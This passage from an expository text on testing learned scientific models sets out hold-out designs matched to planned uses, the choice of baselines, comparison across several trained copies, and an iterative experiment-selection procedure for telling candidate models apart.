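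A theory written by an AI model has to pass the same tests as one written by a person, and GPT-6 Astra seldom produced one that did. The explanation can be fluent even when the law is wrong, and a theory with the correct law can still predict less accurately than a tuned fit.

### Testing a learned model

The usual practice of holding out a random sample measures how well a model does on more of the same. To find out whether it will work under new conditions, researchers should hold out everything that shares a condition, chosen to resemble the change they expect:

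| Planned use | What to hold out | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| More cases from the same source | A random sample | The average, or the last value |
| Images from a new hospital | All the images from several hospitals | A simple model that sees only colour and brightness |
| Storms stronger than any on record | Every storm above a threshold | The same network with as much other data removed |
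| Changing two genes at once | Pairs of genes | The sum of the two single effects |
| Changing a gene in a new kind of cell | Every experiment on that kind of cell | The effect of the same change in another kind of cell |
| A new economic policy | All the years after an earlier change of policy | Last year's figures |

The baseline matters as much as the held-out data. It should have access to the same useful information as the model, because otherwise the model may get credit for information that a simple rule could have used just as well. This is why the additive rule was a much more informative baseline for the cell models than "no change". The metric needs checking too, as it did for those models.

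It also helps to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and compare their predictions under the planned conditions. If the predictions differ, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the copies may all have learned the same shortcut, as with the ink on the skin. Researchers should also settle their choices before they look at the held-out data, which Phillips did not do with his seven-month lag.

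The clearest sign that a question needs a new experiment is that two models fit all the existing data but predict different results in the planned use. Khanzadeh and colleagues developed a procedure for this situation. They list the candidate models, find an intervention for which some of the predictions differ, carry it out, discard the models that were wrong, and repeat until the remaining models make the same predictions for every intervention up to a chosen size. For their digit-reading networks, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. Crick, Wang and Bauer had used the same logic when they turned from X-ray photographs to the linking number.

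The procedure's guarantee that the surviving models are right holds only if the correct model was among the original candidates. In some of Khanzadeh and colleagues' tests, none of the candidates allowed for how the network worked, and the guarantee could fail without warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees. It therefore makes sense to choose some experiments without using the candidate models.

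An experiment is also necessary when the factor someone plans to change has never varied in the data, or has varied only together with something else. No test on the decades of data that NeuralGCM learned from could have separated the effects of a warming sea from those of rising carbon dioxide. A natural experiment is enough if the two factors varied separately at some other point in the past. Otherwise, someone has to vary them separately on purpose. Where that is impossible, as with the temperature of the whole sea, forecasters have to rely on mechanisms that have passed tests elsewhere.
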